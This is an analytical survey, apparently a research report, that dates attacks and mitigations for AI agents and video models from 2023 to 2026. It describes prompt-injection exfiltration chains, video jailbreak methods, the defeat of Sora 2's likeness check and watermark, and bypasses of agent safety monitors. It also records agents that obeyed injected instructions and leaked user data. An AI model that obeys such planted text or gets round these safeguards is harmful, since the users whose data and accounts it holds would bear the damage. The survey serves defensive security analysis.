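OpenAI wrote in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" but that its process can "materially reduce real-world risk over time". It compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate but which banks and email providers can make less profitable. A scam that fools one person may not fool the next, but all Atlas users rely on the same agent, so an attacker can reuse a successful injection until OpenAI fixes the weakness. This makes each failure more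 serious and a fast repair process valuable.

Critics doubt that faster repairs are enough. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Nolan that this kind of testing can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic". He wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) that current language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, and that blocking these attacks as a class will require new basic science.

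Anthropic's results support OpenAI's claim up to a point, since Anthropic's browser agent became much harder to attack within a few months. But a low attack success rate against one attacker may not last, as Opus 5's coding results showed after Gray Swan retrained its attacker in 2026. OpenAI's post gives no success rate for Atlas before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer the browser became. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 resisted injections well when they were typed directly into a chat, but less well when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

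### The three dates for computer use in December 2025

By the end of 2025, only Claude for Chrome had a published test that met the 5% limit. Its date of effective mitigation was provisional because the six-month waiting period ran until May 2026. The result did not extend to agents that control a whole computer. Claude Opus 4.6 was still well above the limit on a graphical interface in February 2026.

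Anthropic's own tests of Claude for Chrome, published on release day, showed that some attacks still worked with the new safeguards on. If those tests count as the first published attack, the product's attack lag is zero. The date of the first published attack on ChatGPT agent has not been established. OpenAI's tests cannot be used to date it, because they covered the model without the other safeguards and so do not show that an attack worked on the released product.

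| Product | Release | First published attack | Effective mitigation | Attack lag | Mitigation lag on 31 December 2025 | Exposure window on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | 24 October 2024 | none | 2 days | at least 433 days | at least 435 days |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | by 17 February 2025 | none | at most 25 days | at least 317 days | at least 342 days |
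| Comet, limited release | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | none | 42 days | at least 133 days | at least 175 days |
| Comet, general release | 2 October 2025 | 20 August 2025 | none | −43 days | at least 133 days | at least 90 days |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | unknown | none | unknown | unknown | at least 167 days |
| Claude for Chrome, pilot | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | November 2025, provisional | 0 days | about 3 months | about 3 months |
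| ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | none | 0 days | at least 71 days | at least 71 days |

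## Video, as input and as output

Some AI models answer questions about videos, and others make videos from written descriptions. An attacker can hide a request or an instruction in a video given to the first kind. With the second kind, the attacker is usually the user, who wants footage that the developer's rules forbid, such as a convincing fake of a real person.

### The release of video input

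Google opened its Gemini Pro model to developers on 13 December 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google unleashes Gemini Pro for enterprises and developers to build on* (2023), a version called Gemini Pro Vision accepted images or video. *Gemini, Google's most capable model, is now available on Vertex AI* (Gokturk, 2023) also lists video among the inputs that applications on Google's cloud platform could process. But Google's *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro* (2023) mentions only text and images, so the December date for video input is slightly uncertain.

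A stricter launch date would be 9 April 2024, when Google opened a public preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro (Vahdat, 2024). Some people had access earlier. In *The killer app of Gemini Pro 1.5 is video*, Willison (2024) described trying video input in February through Google AI Studio, a web tool for developers.

### The first attacks through video

Video models usually work from a sample of frames, which they process much like still images. Most attacks on images therefore have an obvious equivalent in video.

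*FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, March 2024) presented the first attack designed for video models. Altering fewer than a fifth of a video's frames, too slightly for people to notice, made open models give wrong or nonsensical answers. The attack showed that the models were easy to disrupt, but it did not make them produce anything forbidden.

In a 2024 demonstration on Embrace The Red, Rehberger showed that a video could also carry a prompt injection. He put written instructions in the frames, and Google AI Studio leaked data through an image link when it analysed the footage. Google later closed the leak with another specific fix.

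Jailbreaks came later. *VideoJail* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used video generators to turn harmful images into footage and reported success rates of about 96% on two open models. Against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could detect harmful pictures, a jigsaw-like method succeeded 92.13% of the time. Hu, Gu and colleagues presented the work at a 2025 workshop, and by June *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) had included the attack in its tests.

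### Harmless questions about harmful videos

In May 2025, *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models with 1,132 ten-second videos. Each video came with two typed questions. One stated the harmful aim directly, while the other replaced the harmful words with a reference to the footage, such as "the device shown in the video". The attack success rate averaged 39.1% with the direct questions and 67.2% with the disguised ones. The table shows the results for five commercial models.

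| Model | Openly harmful question | Disguised question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8% | 19.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.9% | 64.1% |

Part of each rate comes from requests for specialised advice, which do relatively little harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on disguised questions was 75% in that category but only 1% for violent crime. Still, every model did worse when the video carried the harmful meaning. The likely reason is that safety training on text had not fully extended to visual input, as Gong and colleagues found for images.

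The attack success rate was 8.6 percentage points higher with video than with still images. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the success rate on disguised questions rose from 66.9% with one frame to 77.2% with 64 frames.

In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes video more effective. They joined up to four short clips related to a harmful request and wrote the request across the bottom of the picture. They compared this footage with three alternatives. The table gives average success rates across different numbers of clips or frames.

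| Model | Frames sent as images | Video showing only the text | One clip repeated | Different clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 68.1% | 63.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.9% | 72.3% | 55.0% | 72.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5% | 64.7% | 44.9% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 33.4% | 40.8% | 28.3% | 49.9% |

Frames from the same footage were 14 to 26 points less effective when sent as separate images, which is good evidence that these models apply weaker safeguards to video. The evidence that movement matters is more mixed, because on two of the four models a motionless video of the written request worked almost as well as the varied clips.

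### Video-driven prompting

*Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, a paper by Wang, He and colleagues at the CVPR 2026 computer-vision conference, compares video attacks with existing image attacks. The researchers tested three open models on 2,000 harmful requests. To save money, they tested the two commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on only 160 requests.

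They first turned image attacks into motionless videos by repeating each picture four times. FigStep, which presents a forbidden request as a picture of text, rose from an average of 25.9% to 28.6%. But of the six kinds of image they tried, three did slightly better as video and three slightly worse, so repeating a picture does not reliably strengthen an attack.

Their own method shows several rewordings of the request in successive frames. It uses a separate model that compares images to select the frames that most resemble harmless ones. Wang and colleagues had found that a model was less likely to refuse when its internal representation of a harmful request was close to that of a harmless one.

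| Model | FigStep image | FigStep image repeated as video | Video-driven prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 35.3% | 36.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.8% | 34.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.7% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 22.5% | 28.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4% | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| Average | 25.9% | 28.6% | 36.4% |

The new method had the highest rate on every model and doubled FigStep's rate on Gemini. Only 2.7 points of the average increase came from turning the picture into a video. The rest came from the varied frames and a different typed prompt, so the comparison does not measure the effect of video alone.

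Wang and colleagues also retested the jigsaw version of VideoJail. It succeeded 23.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.3% against VideoLLaMA2, partly because some models could not solve the puzzle. Hu and colleagues had reported a 92.13% success rate against an older Gemini model. The difference may reflect different requests and judges as well as better safeguards.

As a defence, the researchers wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that told the model to examine video closely. The prompt cut FigStep's success rate from 24.3% to 0.6% and stopped the repeated-picture version entirely. The researchers' own attack still worked 26.3% of the time, down from 38.8%, although the paper describes the prompt as neutralising both static and dynamic attacks.

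### A frame filter that lasted three months

The models' safeguards work better on images than on video, so Kang and colleagues tried using the image safeguards to protect against video attacks. Their filter takes a random frame from the video and asks the model whether the frame is safe before the model processes the rest. Across four open models, the filter reduced the average attack success rate from 67.3% to 17.4%, while two kinds of warning prompt reduced it to 52.8% and 29.5%. With the filter, 0.6% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-VL-8B and 33.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

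These results date from June 2026. In September, *SceneJail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that kept a 72.3% success rate under image filtering. The attack displays the request a few words at a time, so a single frame may contain nothing recognisably harmful. FigStep's split pictures got past GPT-4V's text screening in much the same way in 2023.

SceneJail also places the request in a fitting scene, such as one where a character reads or completes a document, so the model may treat it as part of the task in the video. If an attempt fails, the attack changes the scene or the accompanying typed prompt and tries again. On one set of harmful requests, its two versions succeeded between 82.0% and 86.9% of the time against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attack gets several tries per request, so these rates are not directly comparable with the results for video-driven prompting.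 But they show that commercial models were still vulnerable to adaptive attacks through video almost three years after Google's first release.

### Why the jailbreaks came later than for images

Researchers had jailbroken open image models before ChatGPT accepted pictures, but published jailbreaks of commercial video models appeared more than a year after Gemini Pro Vision was released. Cost is one possible explanation, since Video-SafetyBench required commercial image and video generators, including Sora, and people to check the results.

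An attacker did not need realistic footage. Gong and colleagues had posted FigStep in November 2023, and when Gemini Pro Vision came out the following month, anyone could have made a video by repeating one of the paper's pictures in every frame. That crude attack might not have worked on the first Gemini model, but trying it would have taken little effort.

Lack of attention better explains the long delay. ChatGPT's image feature reached millions of curious users, while Google first offered video input to developers. In November 2024, the survey by Liu and colleagues still called video and audio "relatively underexplored" in research on jailbreaks. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted that video lacked the comprehensive safety benchmarks available for text and images, and *SafeVid* introduced a dataset for video safety training only in May 2025. The delay is therefore weak evidence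 that video models were hard to attack.

### Sora 2 and the consent check

OpenAI's first Sora model debuted in early 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI at first limited it to testers and selected artists, then released it to paying ChatGPT users that December.

Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with sound, more realistic pictures and a social app for sharing videos. The app was invitation-only but reached a million downloads in under five days. Developers could build Sora 2 into their own products from 6 October, according to TechInformed.

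A feature called cameos let users put themselves and consenting friends into videos. To register a likeness, users had to appear on a live camera, turn their head, say some numbers and state that they were not impersonating anyone. OpenAI promised users "end-to-end" control of their likeness.

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, defeated this check within 24 hours of the launch. In *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*, Colman, its chief executive, describes how staff used public footage of chief executives and entertainers to create live deepfakes with cloned voices. Every impersonation they tried passed, though Colman does not say how many there were. Colman also says that the company's own product recognised all the fakes, and the post ends with an invitation to buy that product.

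The company had an obvious interest in this result, but OpenAI did not dispute it. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" and that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora. Colman told Ostrovsky that the tools were available to anyone and that "any smart 10th grader" could work out how to use them. These accounts leave it uncertain how many people could have repeated the attack, but a check meant to stop impersonation had failed against the kind of fake it most needed to catch.

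### Removing the watermark

OpenAI put a moving logo on every Sora 2 video, along with metadata that identified the video as AI-generated. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three websites that offered to remove the logo, and each did so within seconds. Hany Farid, a digital-forensics expert, told 404 Media that such tools had appeared within hours of earlier releases too. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, said she had also seen tools that stripped out the metadata.

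As a further safeguard, OpenAI had an internal search system that could trace a video back to Sora. This might help an investigator afterwards, but it does not warn someone who sees the video on another site. Tobac pointed to a Sora video on TikTok that had no watermark and almost five million likes.

Even an intact watermark did not always prevent deception. The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* reports that fake clips of police pepper-spraying protesters spread in early October with the watermark still visible. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found that millions of users had shared them believing they were real.

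### Broken safeguards and permissive rules

The fake identities and watermark removers defeated existing OpenAI safeguards. Users also got around Sora's name filters. Farid said Sora blocked requests that mentioned Hitler, but people could describe his appearance instead. NewsGuard obtained a lookalike of Ukraine's president at least once with a vague description. It could not repeat this on 15 and 16 October, and similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk failed. OpenAI may have tightened the filter in between, or the first success may have been luck.

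In its main test, which involved less trickery, NewsGuard asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims then circulating online and got convincing results for 16, including 11 on the first try. OpenAI's rules prohibited misleading videos, so this was mostly a failure to enforce them.

Other early controversies resulted from what OpenAI allowed. Within hours of the launch, users were making videos of copyrighted cartoon characters as Nazis and criminals. They did not have to bypass a safeguard to use the characters, and OpenAI later restricted such videos. It also allowed depictions of historical figures. In October, after users made racist and offensive videos of Martin Luther King, it blocked videos of him but said there were "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures".

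This difference affects how quickly a company can respond. OpenAI could change a permissive rule in days, but it then had to enforce the new one. Fixing the consent check required better detection of live deepfakes, and attackers could keep improving the deepfakes.

### What happened to Sora and later generators

By March 2026, OpenAI let users animate photographs of family and friends if they stated that they had the consent of everyone shown (*Creating with Sora safely*, 23 March 2026). This relied on the user's word, whereas the original check had at least required a live face. OpenAI compensated with stricter limits on what these videos could show. It also described scanning prompts, video frames and transcripts for harmful content, but did not report how often attacks on any of its safeguards succeeded.

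OpenAI announced the next day that it would close Sora. Axios noted that Sora was using a lot of computing power while AI companies were short of it. According to *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), OpenAI also dropped plans for video generation in ChatGPT and wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled developer access to end on 24 September (OpenAI, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*).

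Research on other video generators suggests that the technical problem remained. *SafeCA* (August 2026) tested a defence that adjusts how a generator links the words of a request to the picture. Across five kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded 9.5% to 24.3% of the time with the defence, and up to 61.1% without it. On one benchmark, four earlier defences left success rates of 29.7% to 45.4%. Even the best result in *SafeCA* is almost twice the 5% limit. These experiments cannot show whether attackers defeated the safeguards of commercial generators launched in 2026 as quickly as they had defeated Sora 2's.

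### The dates for video input and output

Rehberger demonstrated the first published attack on video input in 2024, so the attack lag is at most 384 days from Google's December 2023 release. If only jailbreaks count, the lag is at most 535 days, because Video-SafetyBench was public by the end of May 2025. If the release is dated to 9 April 2024 instead, the maximums are 266 and 417 days.

Reality Defender attacked Sora 2 within a day, but the earliest firm date for the attack's publication is 20 October, the date of Ostrovsky's article. No published test had shown effective mitigation by the time the app closed. The closure ended access to the product, but videos that people had already copied elsewhere could keep circulating.

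| Feature and attack | Release | First published attack | Effective mitigation | Attack lag | Mitigation lag | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video input, prompt injection, to 5 December 2026 | 13 December 2023 | by 31 December 2024 | none | at most 384 days | at least 704 days | at least 1,088 days |
| Video input, jailbreak, to 5 December 2026 | 13 December 2023 | by 31 May 2025 | none | at most 535 days | at least 553 days | at least 1,088 days |
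| Sora 2 app, false likenesses, to its closure on 26 April 2026 | 30 September 2025 | by 20 October 2025 | none | at most 20 days | at least 188 days | at least 208 days |

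## Personal and coding agents in 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to sell tools, browsing and computer use together as one product. A personal agent acts in its owner's email, calendar and online accounts, often while the owner is doing something else. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and installs software on a programmer's computer. From the first day, both can normally access private data, read text from strangers and send data out. The companies had three years of published attacks to learn from by then, so these launches are a fair test of whether the gap was closing.

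### Cowork, OpenClaw, Spark and Dots

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, around 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Max plan subscribers. On 14 January, Willison (2026) linked to an attack on it by the security firm PromptArmor. Cowork could send data only to approved internet domains, but these included Anthropic's own service for developers. The attack made Cowork upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Writer and Google's Bard had a similar flaw in 2023 because they trusted domains that outsiders could use. By 16 January, Anthropic had extended Cowork to its $20 plan.

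OpenClaw is an open-source assistant, built by Peter Steinberger, that people run themselves and control through messaging apps. Early in 2026, when it was two months old, it had more than 114,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each owner chooses the model, instructions and accounts, so testing one copy reveals little about the others.

At its developer conference in May, Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. According to Google, each task runs on a fresh virtual machine (an isolated computer simulated in software), a gateway checks outgoing traffic for private data, and the agent never receives the user's credentials. Only the announcement has a firm date.

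OpenAI had launched its Dots agents by 29 September, when Engadget covered them (Bonifacic, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*). They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Quick news searches found no attack on Dots published by 5 December, 67 days after the Engadget article, but they could easily have missed a researcher's blog post.

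### Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September with the most detailed public account of its defences. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta assumed attackers would sometimes manipulate the agent successfully and tried to limit the damage. Each user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and the agent runs in an isolated part of it and never receives real passwords. A separate program, Sentinel, controls everything the agent sends out, and other models look for prompt injections. Meta also offered researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affected a single user.

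Meta found at least one serious problem before launching Muse. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases.

The first public attack came through the Mac app, which Meta released on 17 September. Four days later, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already on a Mac could take over the user's Muse session, and used this to locate a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day and stressed that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely. Wardle replied that an attacker could trick someone into running the necessary command (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). Muse had passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days.

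By 25 September, the press was reporting another flaw, which could have exposed a user's virtual machine. A researcher had submitted it through Meta's bounty programme, and Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse (Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026)).

On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec published an attack that needed only a malicious web page. *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes three steps. A flaw in the browser that Muse used to make PDFs let the page run its own code. Sentinel misclassified some outgoing requests, so the attack could send out the user's chats and stored memories without an approval prompt. A flaw in Linux then gave the researchers control of the whole virtual machine, including the password store and Sentinel.

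The researchers did not get into other users' machines or the server underneath, so Meta's design contained part of the damage. NebuSec reported that Meta had fixed every weakness before publication, but Meta had not confirmed this, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). Cornelißen argues that a control outside the virtual machine would have been harder to bypass.

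Neither Wardle nor NebuSec used prompt injection. NebuSec's attack still belongs in the history of this modality because it arrived through a page the agent opened. Wardle's is a more doubtful case because it needed malware on the user's computer.

| Product | Release | First published attack | Attack lag | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | about 12 January 2026 | by 14 January 2026 | about 2 days | not established |
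| OpenClaw | late 2025 | not established | not established | not established |
| Gemini Spark | announced in May 2026 | not established | not established | not established |
| Muse, Mac app | 17 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 4 days | fixed within a day |
| Muse, cloud agent | 8 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | at most 73 days | fixed before publication, according to NebuSec |
| Dots | by 29 September 2026 | none found | at least 67 days | none needed so far |

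### 6,000 emails and 720 failed attempts

There is good evidence that models themselves became harder to compromise through prompt injection. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw assistant some secrets and challenged the public to extract them by email. By late June, about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, and all had failed. The experiment cost him $500 in model use, and Google suspended the email account because so many messages were arriving.

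The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's February tests of the same model on a graphical interface, a single attack had succeeded 17.8% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from the setting. Irarrázaval told the assistant never to reveal credentials, change its own files or run code because of an email. Those rules suit a contest, but an assistant that must act on its owner's messages could not follow all of them so strictly. The contest's attackers were also volunteers with one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic used an automated attacker that improves over many rounds.

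The second result concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode", in which a separate model reviews each action before it runs and blocks any that go beyond the user's task or seem to result from hostile text in a file or web page. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the software versions available on 17 July.

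Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans from 14 August. On 27 August, Willison relayed an outside researcher's report of defeating the check.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, the company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, letting through about one in nine. Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but the difference is large. It suggests that user approval was a weak safeguard in earlier products such as Operator, which relied heavily on it.

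### Results by type of environment

When Anthropic retested Opus 5 in September, the success rate of attacks depended heavily on where the agent worked. No attack succeeded in the browser, but 3.57% of attempts did when the agent controlled a whole computer. On coding tasks the rate was 18.21% even with probes on, in a test that favoured the attacker and allowed 200 tries at each scenario. A company that quoted only its browser result would badly mislead programmers.

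According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of the indirect ones that an agent meets in emails and web pages. The 2.87% failure rate for indirect injections is under the 5% limit for effective mitigation, but it cannot be compared with Anthropic's rates without knowing the environment and how many tries the attacker had.

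Research published in June suggests why good results may not carry over to new attacks. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how models decide whether text comes from the user, the model itself or somewhere else. The models relied heavily on writing style, even when labels in the input gave the correct source. Attacks written in the expected style succeeded 61% of the time on average. Rewording them in ways a person would hardly notice cut this to 10%. According to Willison, the researchers expect defenders to keep responding to new variants until models can reliably tell who wrote what.

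### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The attacker reaches even odds after 693 attempts. The attacker can also spread the attempts across many targets by sending the same email to 1,000 people whose agents run on the same model, so that each person receives only one message.

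Running the same calculation in reverse shows how much a perfect score proves. The last column gives the highest success rate per attempt that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes.

| Test | Failed attempts | Chance of no successes if the true rate is 0.1% | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw by email | 6,000 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Claude Code in auto mode | 720 | 49% | 0.4% |

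The email contest is therefore strong evidence that the attack success rate for that assistant and those attackers was below 0.1%. The Claude Code test is much weaker evidence, because a true rate of 0.1% would produce a perfect score about half the time. Even at a rate of 0.05%, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

These limits are too low because the attempts surely resembled one another. Counting each of the 2,000 contestants as one trial raises the first limit to 0.15%. Counting each of the 72 scenarios as one trial raises the second to 4.1%, just within the 5% standard. More varied scenarios would help tighten the second limit, but more attempts at the same scenarios would add little.

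### July's attacks and some familiar leaks

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July. One team, from Manifold Security, found that any other extension in the user's browser could start certain built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome. Claude's extension waited for a click before running a task but did not check that a person had clicked. An attacker could therefore make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this would happen silently.

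The attack required a malicious extension in the victim's browser, so it was harder to carry out than planting text on a web page. But training against prompt injection would not have stopped it, since Claude received what looked like a legitimate request from its user. The very low injection rates Anthropic had published for its extension did not cover this kind of attack. Another of the four attacks involved poisoned memory. Later that month, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a phishing link could make OpenAI's tool create malicious agents.

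The letter-by-letter leak from Claude's web-fetching tool also became public in July. Ayush Paul had discovered that the tool followed links inside pages it had already opened, and used this to obtain the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and stopped the tool from following such links. This stopped the leak but also removed an ordinary part of browsing.

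Image links, which had leaked data from ChatGPT in 2023, were a problem again in 2026. In January, researchers used one to send email content from the assistant Superhuman AI to an attacker's Google form. In May, others showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send its own user an email with images that leaked links to the user's files. Superhuman issued a fix quickly. Both companies had released products with a flaw the industry had known about for almost three years.

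The hardest case to repair was in Copilot for Word. Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the document a user was writing and copy the instructions into it. If somebody later used that document as a source, the attack could repeat without the attacker's original file. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published the attack in July, but according to Willison, it still had no fix that covered the whole class of attacks.

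Cross (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, that OpenAI had found similar self-copying instructions with its own automated attacker. Agents copied them into their own emails and files, though only in simulations. Self-copying makes a low success rate more dangerous because the attacker starts with one document, and each successful infection then creates more attempts without further work by the attacker.

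### Lockdown Mode

By March, OpenAI had largely given up on filtering as the main defence. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that effective injections now resemble the tricks people use on office workers. One example from 2025 was disguised as a routine follow-up about staffing and worked 50% of the time in testing. Recognising such a message is much the same problem as detecting a lie, and a filter often lacks the context it would need.

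OpenAI therefore concentrates on the harmful action itself, such as an agent sending private information to a stranger. Its Safe Url system tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send out something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for approval. The study of 1,053 developers gives reason to doubt how well asking for approval works.

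Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to personal accounts by 5 June, is stricter. It limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules, and no AI model can make exceptions. Suppose a user uploads a document containing hidden instructions to send the conversation to an outside address. ChatGPT may still follow the instructions, but the rules block the request that would carry the data. The instructions can still distort ChatGPT's answer, because Lockdown Mode doesn't remove them from the document.

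Lockdown Mode increases security by restricting most of what makes ChatGPT an agent. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables live web browsing, Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended it for people at elevated risk and said it was not meant for everyone. Willison liked the design but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined data thief.

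Fixed rules also have to cover every route by which data can leave. By 6 November, the security firm Check Point had found one that OpenAI had missed. ChatGPT displayed previews of web pages inside a restricted frame, but popup windows opened from a preview were not restricted and could send data out. OpenAI patched the flaw. An advantage of fixed rules is that closing an overlooked route is much easier than teaching a model to recognise every deceptive email, but users were still unprotected until somebody found this one.

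### Evidence of criminal use

Most attacks on agents are still demonstrations by researchers. But in August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection.

At least one attacker had already exploited an injection flaw. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used Claude Code to sort bug reports that anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could lead, through several steps, to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Cline's makers did not act promptly on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version. It only installed OpenClaw on users' computers, but the attacker could have chosen a far more harmful program.

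Thieves also took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email address on file. Their targets included the Obama White House account and the cosmetics chain Sephora, and they resold short usernames, some of which can sell for six figures, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. Meta had let the chatbot hand over accounts without adequately checking who was asking. Because the thieves made a plain request, which barely counts as prompt injection, better injection training would not necessarily have helped.

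### Whether any 2026 defence was effective

None of the 2026 defences described above had met the definition of effective mitigation by 5 December. The results for Opus 5, auto mode and GPT-6 Sol all date from after 5 June, so they are too recent to meet the six-month waiting period. The Claude Code test used scenarios new to Anthropic, which is better than reusing familiar ones, but it would have counted as adaptive only if the attackers had redesigned their attacks around auto mode.

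Lockdown Mode instead fails because Check Point's bypass appeared about 154 days after the June release, before the waiting period ended. Even if OpenAI had published a perfect test result at launch, it would not have held for long enough.

Claude for Chrome has the best claim to being secured, based on its 1.4% result from November 2025. Its six-month waiting period ended in May 2026, before Manifold's July attack, which did not use prompt injection. It is safer to treat the date it was secured as provisional until someone has checked every injection reported against the extension during those six months. Even a confirmed date would cover only injections through web content.

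The gap narrowed in some ways. An ordinary malicious email was much less likely to hijack a leading model in late 2026 than a year earlier, and companies often fixed reported flaws within days. But agents gained more accounts, longer memories and more freedom to act without approval, and researchers kept finding ways to compromise them through the software around the model. For someone deciding whether to connect a bank account or a work inbox to an agent, these risks matter at least as much as the improvements.

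## The launches compared, and why the gap recurs

Seventeen launches since May 2023 have usable release dates, and 15 of them also have a dated first attack. For those 15, the median time from release to first attack is 20 days, with a range of 0 to 384 days. Only two of the 17, both Anthropic products, have a date for effective mitigation, and both dates are provisional.

In the table, "none" means that no known published test met the standard by 5 December 2026. Exposure windows run to that date or, for Sora 2, to the app's closure. A window continues if the company replaced the product with a similar one. Lags and windows are in days.

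| Launch | Release | First published attack | First specific fix | Effective mitigation | Attack lag | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plug-ins | 12 May 2023 | 15 May 2023 | 2023, day unknown | none | 3 | at least 1,303 |
| ChatGPT's older voice mode | 25 September 2023 | 29 May 2024 | unknown | none | at most 247 | at least 1,167 |
| ChatGPT images | 25 September 2023 | by 14 October 2023 | by 21 December 2023 | none | at most 19 | at least 1,167 |
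| Gemini video input | 13 December 2023 | by 31 December 2024 | day unknown | none | at most 384 | at least 1,088 |
| ChatGPT native speech | 24 September 2024 | by 23 May 2025 | unknown | none | at most 241 | at least 802 |
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | 24 October 2024 | unknown | July 2026, provisional | 2 | about 630 |
| Model Context Protocol | 25 November 2024 | 1 April 2025 | unknown | none | at most 127 | at least 740 |
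| Operator | 23 January 2025 | by 17 February 2025 | about 10 February 2025 | none | at most 25 | at least 681 |
| Comet | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | late July 2025, incomplete | none | 42 | at least 514 |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | unknown | unknown | none | unknown | at least 506 |
| Claude for Chrome, pilot | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | November 2025, provisional | 0 | about 90 |
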